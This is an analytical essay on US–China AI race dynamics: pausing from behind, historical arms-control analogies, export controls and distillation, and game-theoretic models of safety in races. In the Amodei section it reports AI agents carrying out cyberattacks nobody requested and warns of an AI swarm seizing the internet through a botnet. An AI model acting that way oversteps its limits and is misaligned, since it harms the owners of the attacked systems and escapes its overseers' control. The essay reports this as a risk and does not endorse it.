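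### Pausing from behind

A trailing power that cannot win may do better by stopping first and proving that it has stopped. *Pause from Behind / Losing Heroically* makes this argument about a race in which the first state to cross some threshold either controls the world or loses control of its AI, which then kills everyone. A longer pause before the threshold makes loss of control less likely. If the trailing power will lose anyway, it should prefer to lose to a rival that has taken time to work on safety.

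Four conditions have to hold for the trailing power:

- It has no chance of overtaking at the speeds both sides now maintain.
- The leading power will not slow down by itself for long enough to be overtaken.
- The trailing power would rather survive under its rival than see AI take over.
- The first state across the threshold gains a decisive advantage, and second place brings no reward worth racing for.

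Under these conditions, the trailing power benefits from stopping first even if it thinks the overall danger is small or is not confident that its rival will respond. If a pause by the leading power would lower the risk of takeover by 10 percentage points, and there is a 30% chance that the leading power will pause in reply, stopping first lowers the risk by 3 points on average. The trailing power gives up nothing by stopping, because it was never going to win.

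For the leading power to pause too, it must know that its rival has stopped and be able to tell if it resumes. It must also be confident that the rival could not catch up if both resumed, and that no new technical approach would appear during the pause and let the rival overtake it. The leading power can then wait without weakening its position, and it too can choose between winning with a higher risk of disaster and winning with a lower one. The Fernández Domingos and Han experiment is slightly encouraging here because players were more likely to switch to safe development after a rival had played safe.

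The argument for stopping is valid under these conditions, but even a small chance of overtaking the leader can change the trailing power's conclusion. Suppose the trailing power values winning at 100, losing but surviving at 50, and an AI takeover at 0. The risk of takeover is 30%, or 27% on average if the trailing power stops first. Stopping is then worth 36.5, and racing with no chance of winning is worth 35. If racing gave the trailing power a 5% chance of winning, it would be worth 36.75, which is more than stopping. This example assumes that the trailing power's own racing adds no danger, which favors racing.

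A power seven months behind can hardly rule out a 5% chance of overtaking the leader. The essay concedes that a trailing power close to the front might do so with some luck. A state that relies mainly on copying comes closer to meeting the condition of having little chance to overtake, since its progress would slow sharply once it reached the front. But such a state can expect to gain useful second-best systems from the race, so it probably fails the condition that second place brings no reward.

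A trailing power might also refuse limits because it thinks its rival so cruel that an AI takeover would be no worse than defeat. A believable promise from the leading power not to mistreat the losers could therefore do more to encourage restraint than another warning about AI. Making the trailing power's defeat more certain would also give it a stronger reason to stop, but the leading power would have to race harder to achieve that, which is itself dangerous.

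"Pause from behind" makes an argument that its author has since mostly abandoned. In May 2026 the author added that AI may not progress smoothly enough for the essay's scenario, and that a short pause seems far from sufficient to make superintelligence safe. Both doubts are serious, because a sudden leap could make the order of the racers unpredictable, and a pause that barely lowered the risk would leave the trailing power little reason to give up even a slim chance of winning. The argument best suits a state that has clearly lost the race, and states rarely agree that they have lost.

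### The Washington Naval Treaty

Japan once accepted a limit that kept it behind the United States and Britain. At the Washington Conference of 1921–22, the United States proposed a 5:5:3 ratio for the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese capital ships, the battleships and other large warships that dominated naval war. Japan would have 60% of the American tonnage, but its navy wanted 70%.

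Both navies thought the difference between a Japanese fleet at 60% of American strength and one at 70% could decide a war. Japanese planners calculated that they needed at least 70% to win in the Western Pacific, where they would be fighting close to home. American planners broadly agreed, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, so they wanted Japan to have less. The final caps were 525,000 tons for the United States and 315,000 for Japan, according to EBSCO. At 70%, Japan could have had 367,500 tons. The extra 52,500 tons equaled one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

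Japan at first declined the American ratio. Its chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, demanded that the powers freeze fortifications on Pacific islands and naval bases, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Without stronger forward bases, the American and British fleets would struggle to operate near Japan early in a war. Katō accepted the 60% ratio in return for the freeze. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, agreed because he believed Congress would not pay for the bases anyway, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

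Katō also had reasons beyond the military balance. He cited relations with the United States and Japan's finances when he overrode protests from Japanese naval officers. Japan doubted it could afford a shipbuilding race, so it had to compare 60% with what it would have after losing one. Of the three trailing powers, it was closer to the one that expects to fall behind than to the one that expects to catch up.

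The treaty kept Japan's navy smaller, but the limits on bases made that less dangerous in the waters Japan cared about most. A trailing power need not insist on parity if it can get terms under which a smaller force still protects it.

Japan soon became dissatisfied with the settlement. The treaty put no cap on total cruiser tonnage, and the powers competed in cruisers until they agreed on further limits in London in 1930. Japan seized Manchuria the next year, and officers who resented the inferior ratio gained influence in the navy. In new talks in 1934, Japan demanded parity through a common upper limit for all the main naval powers. The United States and Britain refused. On 29 December 1934, Japan gave the two years' notice the treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

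Japan kept to an unequal limit for more than a decade, then rejected it when its aims and politics changed. Its example shows that a trailing power can accept a lower place temporarily, provided that it can recover after the limits end, and that this acceptance may not last as long as the leading power hopes.

That recovery might be much harder in AI. Navies took years to build a battleship, so their rivals had time to count the hulls and respond. An AI system might help build its successor and widen the gap quickly once development restarts. AI also has no obvious counterpart to the Pacific bases, since distance does little to weaken a cyberattack.

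### China and nuclear limits

China has long held that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts to their nuclear arsenals before it will accept limits on its own. In January 2026 it had about 620 warheads, against 5,042 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates reported in UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应无核化* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, again called it unfair, unreasonable and impossible for China to join disarmament talks at this stage.

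The refusal fits a state that expects to gain on its rivals. Trump said in August 2025 that China was "way behind" but would catch up in five years, according to TRT World's *Beijing rejects Trump's call to include China in denuclearisation talks with Russia*. SIPRI is more cautious, estimating that even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. A freeze at today's numbers would prevent even that gain.

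A nuclear power can deter an attack with fewer warheads than its rival, as long as enough of them would survive to strike back. China resists limits on its arsenal even though the gap in warheads does not by itself decide who prevails. If a similar gap in AI threatened its independence, China would have a stronger reason to resist limits. The comparison is imperfect because China can build more warheads without much fear that they will escape human control, so refusing nuclear limits adds less shared danger than racing to superintelligence might.

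China's position may have softened slightly by late 2026. On 19 November, Xi Jinping, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no limits. Xi's statement did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). However, Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that China still insists on those cuts, and an omission from one statement is weak evidence that Beijing has dropped a long-standing condition.

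On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that China would agree to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 warheads. By SIPRI's figures, that would leave the United States with about 3,040, still almost five times as many as China. If Trump's account is accurate, Beijing would accept a limit that kept it well behind, but at a smaller ratio than today's. Feng's less hopeful reading is that Beijing proposes cuts it expects Washington to refuse and uses the prospect of talks to win concessions on other matters, such as arms sales to Taiwan.

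## Why a leading power may refuse parity

A leading power can fear subordination too, because it can lose its lead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranks China getting ahead as the greatest AI risk for the United States (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

A leading power that fears subordination sees parity as a bad exchange. Its lead protects it from subordination and, if large enough, gives it time to pause and make its systems safe before its rival overtakes it. If it grants parity, it gives up both the protection and the time in return for the rival's promise to stop once the two are level. The rival may break that promise, and nobody can measure AI capability well enough to be sure when they are level. If the deal then collapses, the leading power cannot take back what it has given away.

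These doubts can outweigh a real fear of losing control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing control is a loss of 100 and subordination a loss of 60. If the leading power keeps racing, it faces a 15% risk of losing control and a 5% risk of subordination, for an expected loss of 18. Parity would cut the risk of losing control to 5%. The leading power should still refuse parity if it sees more than a 22% chance that its rival would then subordinate it, since 5 + 60 × 0.22 is just over 18. A freeze that left both risks at 5% would reduce its expected loss to 8. A leading power that worries about safety therefore has good reason to propose a slowdown that keeps it ahead.

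### Three things to do with a lead

American officials and executives group three different policies under the phrase "keeping the lead." The United States can develop AI faster. It can slow China down by refusing to sell it chips or by stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. It can also hold back some of its own progress, giving up part of its lead to be more cautious.

A power with a seven-month lead could spend four months on testing and still be three months ahead, if its rival's pace didn't change. If export controls had first stretched the lead to twelve months, it could spend nine months on testing and keep the same margin. Slowing the rival can thus give the leader more time for caution. Going faster can also stretch the lead, but it reduces the time researchers have with each new system, which caution is meant to increase.

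In January 2025, Dario Amodei called for vigorous American development and strong export controls in The Wall Street Journal (Amodei, 2025). By September 2026, he still wanted the controls but also wanted American companies to slow down.

### Amodei's proposal

Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two developments changed his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

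His plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step alone. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

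Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are capable enough to learn from, and he believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, developers would use the time to test models, research what happens inside them, and run their own operations more reliably.

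Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him arguing that Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wants Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on the remote use of data centres outside China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

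The lead looks too short for the plan. Amodei hopes for a year or two, but Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag at seven months. If the United States can slow only by the amount of its lead, the remaining time has to come from a wider lead or from Chinese cooperation. Anthropic argues elsewhere that action against smuggling and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would be about enough. The plan therefore depends on the export controls or an agreement with Beijing.

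The leading power may also never use its lead for safety research. If better models make each month of that research more valuable, a government can always find a reason to wait.

### Whether leaders spend their leads on safety

Anthropic's own record is some evidence that a leader will give up an advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei writes that the company has often sacrificed revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. It has also begun working with outside evaluators. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company and sometimes does not.

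According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. This fits the idea that a lead lets developers wait. But a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, so a late release does little to slow the process that worries Amodei most.

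The American lead also belongs to several competing companies. If Anthropic stopped for four months, its American rivals would probably overtake it before any Chinese company did. Miles Brundage, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Amodei's second step is supposed to solve this problem, but it needs support from a president who thinks a slowdown could let China move ahead. A lead gives a state room to be careful, but so far there is little sign that the American government wants to use its lead that way.

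### What export controls can do

Export controls are based on the assumption that computing power limits AI progress. In testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) said that energy, talent and computing power would decide who leads at the frontier, and called computing power the most important. It is also the easiest to withhold, because the best chips depend on a few companies in the United States and allied countries, while a government cannot stop every idea from crossing a border.

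Washington restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China as early as 2019 and sales of AI chips in 2022, then tightened the chip rules in each of the next three years, according to the think tank CNAS (2025). Washington acted partly out of fear of subordination. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's controls partly to a belief that the first country to build AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

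The controls have helped preserve a large hardware gap. According to The Decoder, an analysis cited by Anthropic projects that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will have 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, and that this alone should put them 13 months ahead, ChinaTalk reports. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months if all four count equally. On that assumption, American companies could move half their computing power from development to safety work and still keep a lead of almost ten months, before accounting for any copying by their rivals.

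### How secure the lead is

Copying makes the real lead much shorter. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, which would roughly explain the gap Epoch measures. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese developers gain still more by following, since they can also buy training data more cheaply a few months later and adopt techniques that American companies have already shown to work.

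Chips also get through. Feith (2026) told the Senate banking committee in June that smuggling and loopholes seemed to have let out vast quantities of the most advanced American AI technology. Chinese developers have also learned to do more with fewer resources, as Brookings describes, although American companies can adopt the same improvements.

American companies are trying to stop the copying. Anthropic reports early evidence that hiding its models' full reasoning and detecting suspicious use have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI reports that the rate at which its testers recovered hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. ChinaTalk is less confident that such defenses will work. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and customers who use a model to write code necessarily see the code and many of the model's actions, both of which Chinese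 companies can train on.

When a rival can copy the leader's models, the lead is hard to extend but may also be hard to lose. ChinaTalk gives the example of American companies that hold back each new model for an extra six months. If copying gives Chinese developers six months of progress, the delay sets them back about as much as it does the Americans, and the gap may hardly change. This is a reason to prefer caution to speed, because the rival speeds up or slows down with the leader.

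It also makes action against distillation less useful than it looks. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower six months behind already needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops. That is close to the 13-month lead the Institute for Progress would expect if nobody distilled anything. The comparison is rough because the two estimates rest on different assumptions, but it suggests that a ban on distillation could double the measured lead and add very little to the time the leading power could stop before the follower catches up.

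### Whether controls make a deal harder

Supporters of a longer lead think it would help diplomacy. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, expect a longer lead to give Washington more leverage in negotiations and more time to manage the risks. Anthropic makes a similar claim about safety talks with Chinese experts. They have a point, since a trailing power that no longer expects to catch up has less reason to refuse a freeze.

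The same controls make it harder for that power to trust the offer. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese observer of technology policy whom Stan quotes, objects that Amodei admits he will need China's cooperation while seeking to slow China down and widen the American lead. Falcucci's *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made people more resistant to cooperating against a common threat. But the study was about public opinion, so it is weak evidence of how Beijing would decide.

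Leverage is also useful only to a government willing to trade it. The United States could offer China more chips in return for limits that Washington could verify. Amodei rules this out in his November essay, which calls for coordination on safety while "holding the line on export controls". China would then face a lower risk of catastrophe, which matters, but its position relative to the United States would not improve.

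Washington has meanwhile loosened its chip export controls without an AI agreement. In January 2026 it moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, which Amodei compared to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Because Washington has already made this concession, it cannot offer it later in exchange for Chinese restraint.

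### Whether anyone could recognise parity

Bauschard questions what Americans mean by a lead, since models are only one part of national power. It is just as hard to say what they would have to give up to reach parity. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

Inspectors would also struggle to verify limits on AI. In their paper for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often identical in function. To check limits on one, inspectors would need to look deep into a state's military and economic secrets.

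This is a good objection to parity, but it also weakens Amodei's plan. A government that may slow down only as far as its lead allows has to know how long the lead is. If its best estimate is seven months but the lead could be anywhere from four to ten, it can safely slow down by only four months.

The Cold War gives some support to the fear that a rival will not stop at parity. The Soviet Union matched the United States in nuclear warheads in the late 1970s and kept adding to its stockpile until the mid-1980s. It still could not dictate terms, because the United States could have destroyed it in return. Being overtaken in AI would be more dangerous if the overtaken power had no similar way to protect itself.

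How much the leading power could recover after a failed deal depends on what it gave up. It cannot take back a model's weights once a rival has copied them. Chips are a partial exception, because they become outdated and the seller can withhold the next generation. If the leading power slows down until its rival catches up, it loses its head start but keeps its laboratories and factories and can speed up again. The argument that parity is irreversible is therefore a strong reason not to share technology, but a much weaker reason not to slow down.

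### The case for parity

A leading power might still do well to accept parity while it has a choice. If its lead will erode anyway, it can trade that lead now for verified limits instead of losing it later for nothing. Parity would answer the trailing power's main objection to an agreement. It would also make the trailing power less tempted to attack, since Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think its chance to act is running out.

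A lead also doesn't protect the leading power from its own AI. Bauschard points out that Amodei warns of systems that escape human control, but treats the same systems as obedient weapons when he discusses China. If the main danger is loss of control, the United States should care less about being seven months ahead and more about whether both countries are careful.

Defenders of the lead can reply that parity would remove the margin that lets one side be careful without the other's agreement. In some models, developers take the most risk when they are almost level. An agreement to maintain parity would have to hold continuously, because either power could pull ahead soon after it failed.

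If Fearon is right that AI would not overcome nuclear deterrence, the leading power has less to fear from parity, but the trailing power also has less to fear from staying behind. The argument therefore supports a freeze as much as parity.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had a far greater lead in atomic weapons than it has in AI today. It was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, offered to give them up.

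Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the atomic industry, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect the rest. Under his plan, no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Most importantly, the authority and its inspections had to be working before the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

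Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the reverse five days later. States would sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. They would negotiate inspections separately, each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits, open its territory and give up its secret bomb programme while the United States still had the bomb. If Washington had then decided that the controls were inadequate, it would have kept its monopoly and known where the Soviet facilities were. Under Gromyko's sequence, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no way to check whether Soviet scientists were building their own. It would have kept the knowledge to make more, but it might have learned of a violation too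 late.

So each government asked the other to take the first large risk. Smaller steps might have helped, but some were hard to divide or reverse. For example, the Soviet Union could not take back what inspectors had learned.

The sequence may not have been the only obstacle. Stalin had ordered an urgent effort to build a bomb the year before, and the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks. Historians still disagree about whether either government would have accepted a fair compromise. On 30 December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

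American leaders also misjudged how long they could safely wait. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build its own. With help from spies inside the American project, it tested one in August 1949.

Amodei's plan partly repeats the sequence of the Baruch Plan, because the United States would keep its advantage in chips while it sought Chinese cooperation on safety. But American companies would slow down before China agreed to anything. China is also much closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in nuclear weapons, so it has less reason to accept an arrangement in which the United States decides when the controls are good enough.

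## How the size of the gap changes the risks each side takes

People who want the United States to keep a wide lead sometimes argue that rivals take the most risk when they are nearly level. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this idea, in which the leading side can be careful only in proportion to its lead. Later researchers changed some of the model's assumptions and found that a wide gap can be more dangerous than a tie.

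### How a lead pays for safety

In the 2013 model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. For a state, enmity measures how bad subordination is compared with loss of control. A state that rates the harm from loss of control at 100 and the harm from subordination at 60 has an enmity of 0.6.

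Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can win only with a safety below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of at most s − Δ, so winning is worth no more than that. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is enmity. The trailing team will therefore hold back if s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety that meets this condition. Armstrong and colleagues also find that the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

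| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 90% |

A leader that tries to be safer than this gives its rival a reason to overtake. If the lead is 0.3, the enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety of 0.8, the rival could win with a safety just under 0.5. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.5 to the rival, while losing would be worth only 0.4.

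Lower enmity reduces the risk more when the lead is large. Halving enmity cuts the risk by 30 percentage points at a lead of 0.3, but by only 5 points at a lead of 0.05. Once the lead is at least as large as enmity, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

These leads are fractions of the delay that full precautions would cause, so a lead of 1 would let the leader take every precaution and still match an opponent that took none. A seven-month lead would count as 0.5 if full precautions delayed a project by 14 months, but only 0.1 if they delayed it by 70 months. Whether the American lead is wide in this sense depends on how long it takes to make AI safe, which nobody knows.

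The lead that matters is the one over the second-best team, which for an American company is probably a domestic competitor. The company's enmity towards that competitor is presumably lower than towards a Chinese one. When all teams know each other's capabilities, having more teams makes the race more dangerous. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 2 and enmity is 1, the average risk of disaster is 42% with two teams and 67% with five.

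There is some reason to doubt that leaders use a lead to act more safely. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players who were ahead showed a weak sign of caution, but it disappeared if they had just played unsafe and their opponent had played safe. In that case, the estimate pointed slightly towards more risk as the lead grew, which suggests that a leader's habits may matter as well as its lead.

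### When luck can decide the race

If the higher score always wins, two equal teams will keep undercutting each other until neither takes any precautions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of this model but lets the weaker side win by luck. It defines a state's performance as its capability minus its safety. A state that leads by d in performance wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. As m grows, even a tiny advantage in performance becomes enough to win.

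The table below works through their formulas for two states that know each other's capabilities and have an enmity of 1.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Risk of disaster if level in capability | Risk of disaster with a capability gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 50% | 46% |
| 10 | 73% | 80% | 71% |
| 50 | 99% | 96% | 75% |

A less decisive race is much safer for evenly matched states, because giving up safety adds little to a state's chance of winning. A leader also has less reason to value its gap in such a race, since a gap of 0.3 lowers the risk by 21 percentage points at a decisiveness of 50 but by only 4 points at a decisiveness of 4.

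Decisiveness may rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, American officials could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take to build. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this certainty made the officials more willing to trade safety for speed. AI may already be at this later stage if more computing power reliably produces better models, as supporters of export controls tend to assume.

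In the basic version of both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. This is a strong assumption, since a trailing power's experiments could also go wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore add a version in which the loser's precautions count too. Each state then benefits less from its own caution and is less willing to be cautious. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 1, and the two states' precautions count equally, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's counted, unless it would have had more safety than it needed.

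### When the trailing power will not wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the trailing power a more active role. In the model, two states learn about a technology over time, and each must decide when to deploy it. Knowledge has three levels, and in every period each state has some chance of moving up a level. A state at the top level can deploy the technology safely and be sure that it works.

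Below the top level, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful AI it can build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. A more powerful AI raises both the chance of winning and the risk of disaster. An attempt can also fail without causing a disaster, and then the race continues. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, where e is enmity, and both states get −1 in a disaster. Enmity is always below 1, so both would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

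A simplified example with invented numbers shows when the trailing power will gamble. If it waits, it has an 80% chance of losing and no risk of disaster. If it deploys now, the risk of disaster is 25%. Its chance of winning is then 50% if it is capable and 10% if it is weak. If deploying brings neither victory nor disaster, it loses.

| Trailing power | Enmity | Value of waiting | Value of deploying now | Better choice |
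|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 0.9 | −0.72 | −0.475 | Deploy |
| Able | 0.3 | −0.24 | −0.325 | Wait |
| Weak | 0.9 | −0.72 | −0.835 | Wait |

The trailing power deploys early only if it badly wants to avoid losing and has a good chance of winning by taking the risk. When both conditions hold, a wide gap is more dangerous than a tie, because a state that has caught up can achieve the same performance more safely. With one set of parameter values that Stafford and colleagues use, the trailing power faces an 11% risk of disaster each time it deploys its best version, but a 1% risk when it deploys something equally powerful after catching up.

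The trailing power waits to deploy if it is weak or enmity is moderate. Catching up then makes the race more dangerous, because it gives the trailing power a version of the technology that it is willing to use. If enmity or performance is low enough, neither state deploys until it has fully mastered the technology, and there is no risk of disaster whatever the size of the gap.

Their main proposition combines the two conditions by multiplying enmity by the performance of the trailing power's current technology. A gap is riskier than a tie if the product is above some threshold, and safer if it is below the threshold but still high enough for someone to take a risk. They prove this only for certain ranges of the other variables, though their calculations suggest the pattern holds more widely. The 2022 paper is a preliminary draft, so its exact thresholds deserve less weight than the reasoning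 behind them.

#### How an able follower changes the leader's choice

A leading power that would otherwise wait may deploy early if it expects its rival to do so. Suppose enmity is 0.9, meaning the leader considers its rival's victory 90% as bad as a disaster, and the leader has an 80% chance of mastering the technology first if both sides wait. Its expected loss from waiting is then 0.18, where a disaster counts as 1. Deploying its best version now would give it a 60% chance of winning, a 20% chance of disaster, and a 20% chance of failing, after which both sides would go back to waiting. The expected loss would be about 0.24, so the leader waits if it expects its rival to wait.

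If the able trailing power from the earlier example will deploy unless the leader ends the race, a leader that waits faces a 25% risk of disaster and a 50% chance of losing the race, for an average loss of 0.70. Deploying first cuts this to 0.34, including the chance that the leader's attempt fails and its rival then tries. The total risk of disaster is 25% either way, but the leader's chance of winning rises from 25% to 65%.

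The leader in this example gives up its caution even though its own technology and aims have not changed. Stafford and colleagues find that leaders will sometimes take such risks partly to end the race before the other side causes a disaster. This motive would disappear if a disaster harmed only the state that caused it, but the paper's main results would still hold because states would still want to avoid losing.

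The leader's caution also depends on what it expects to happen if its rival catches up. If it expects both states to be fairly careful once they are level, it has less to fear from a tie and can wait, but if it expects them to compete recklessly, it has more reason to use its advantage now.

Safer technology can lead both sides to take more risks. In one calculation with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Between about 17% and 20%, the trailing power can be willing to wait, and above 20% the leader can be too. Reducing the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% might therefore raise the total risk of the race. Further improvements below 17% reduce the total risk, so this isn't an argument against safety research. But a partial improvement may not help if it persuades a government to deploy a version it would otherwise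 have held back.

### What each side knows about the other

The size of the gap can affect a state's choices only if the state has some idea of how large it is. Both Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations:

- No state knows any capability, including its own.
- Each state knows only its own capability.
- Each state knows both.

In the 2013 model, disaster is least likely when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the risk of disaster is zero in that case, 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both capabilities are public.

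An ignorant team has little to gain from reducing safety. In this example, lowering safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by only half a percentage point, and adds one percentage point of risk in the half of races it would have won anyway. At full safety the gain and the loss cancel out, so the team has no reason to reduce it.

Governments in 2026 know a good deal about their own companies' models, so it is unrealistic to assume complete ignorance. It is more useful to compare a state that knows only its own capability with one that also knows its rival's. Suppose a state has a capability of 0.8 and an enmity of 1. If it doesn't know its rival's capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.4. If it learns that its rival is at 0.2, its lead is 0.6 and it raises its safety level to 0.6. If it learns that its rival is at 0.7, its lead is only 0.1 and it lowers its safety level to 0.1.

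A trailing power reasons in a similar way. If it learns that it is far behind, it has less reason to cut corners on safety, because doing so is unlikely to win the race. If it learns that it is close, it has more reason to, because a small sacrifice of safety might be enough to win.

In the example of a state at 0.8, good and bad news about its lead cancel out on average if every weaker rival is equally likely. For a state at 1.6, the same information lowers average safety from 0.8 to about 0.69. This happens because a lead above 1 cannot raise safety past its maximum, while a narrow lead still leads to severe cuts.

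Whether public or private knowledge is safer depends partly on how much luck affects the outcome of the race. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. When luck plays a large part, states that learn they are close have less reason to cut corners, so the benefit of discovering wide gaps matters more.

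#### The missile gap and Sputnik

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the race for intercontinental missiles to illustrate the danger of not knowing the size of the gap. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and expected it to have hundreds as early as 1959, so the United States rushed to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

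The race to launch a satellite illustrates the opposite danger, because it intensified when public evidence showed that the two sides were close. President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority because he underestimated Soviet progress. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the American programme became urgent, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

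These cases fit the theory only loosely. The United States went from 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 in 1965, so most of its build-up came after it learned that it was ahead. The model does not explain this. Governments may keep building for reasons that have little to do with the gap, such as commitments they have already made.

#### Seeing a rival's position and seeing its actions

Secrecy looks much worse if states are trying to restrain each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can slow down or stop at any time but see each other's new capabilities only after a delay. During the delay, a company can secretly race ahead while its competitor keeps to a safer pace. A longer delay lets it build a larger lead before the competitor responds.

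If the danger is low, joint restraint fails however short the delay. If the danger is intermediate, restraint can last only if the delay is short enough. If the danger is high, restraint can last however long the delay, because even a side that cheated successfully would risk too much. Fudenberg and Koh model companies, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

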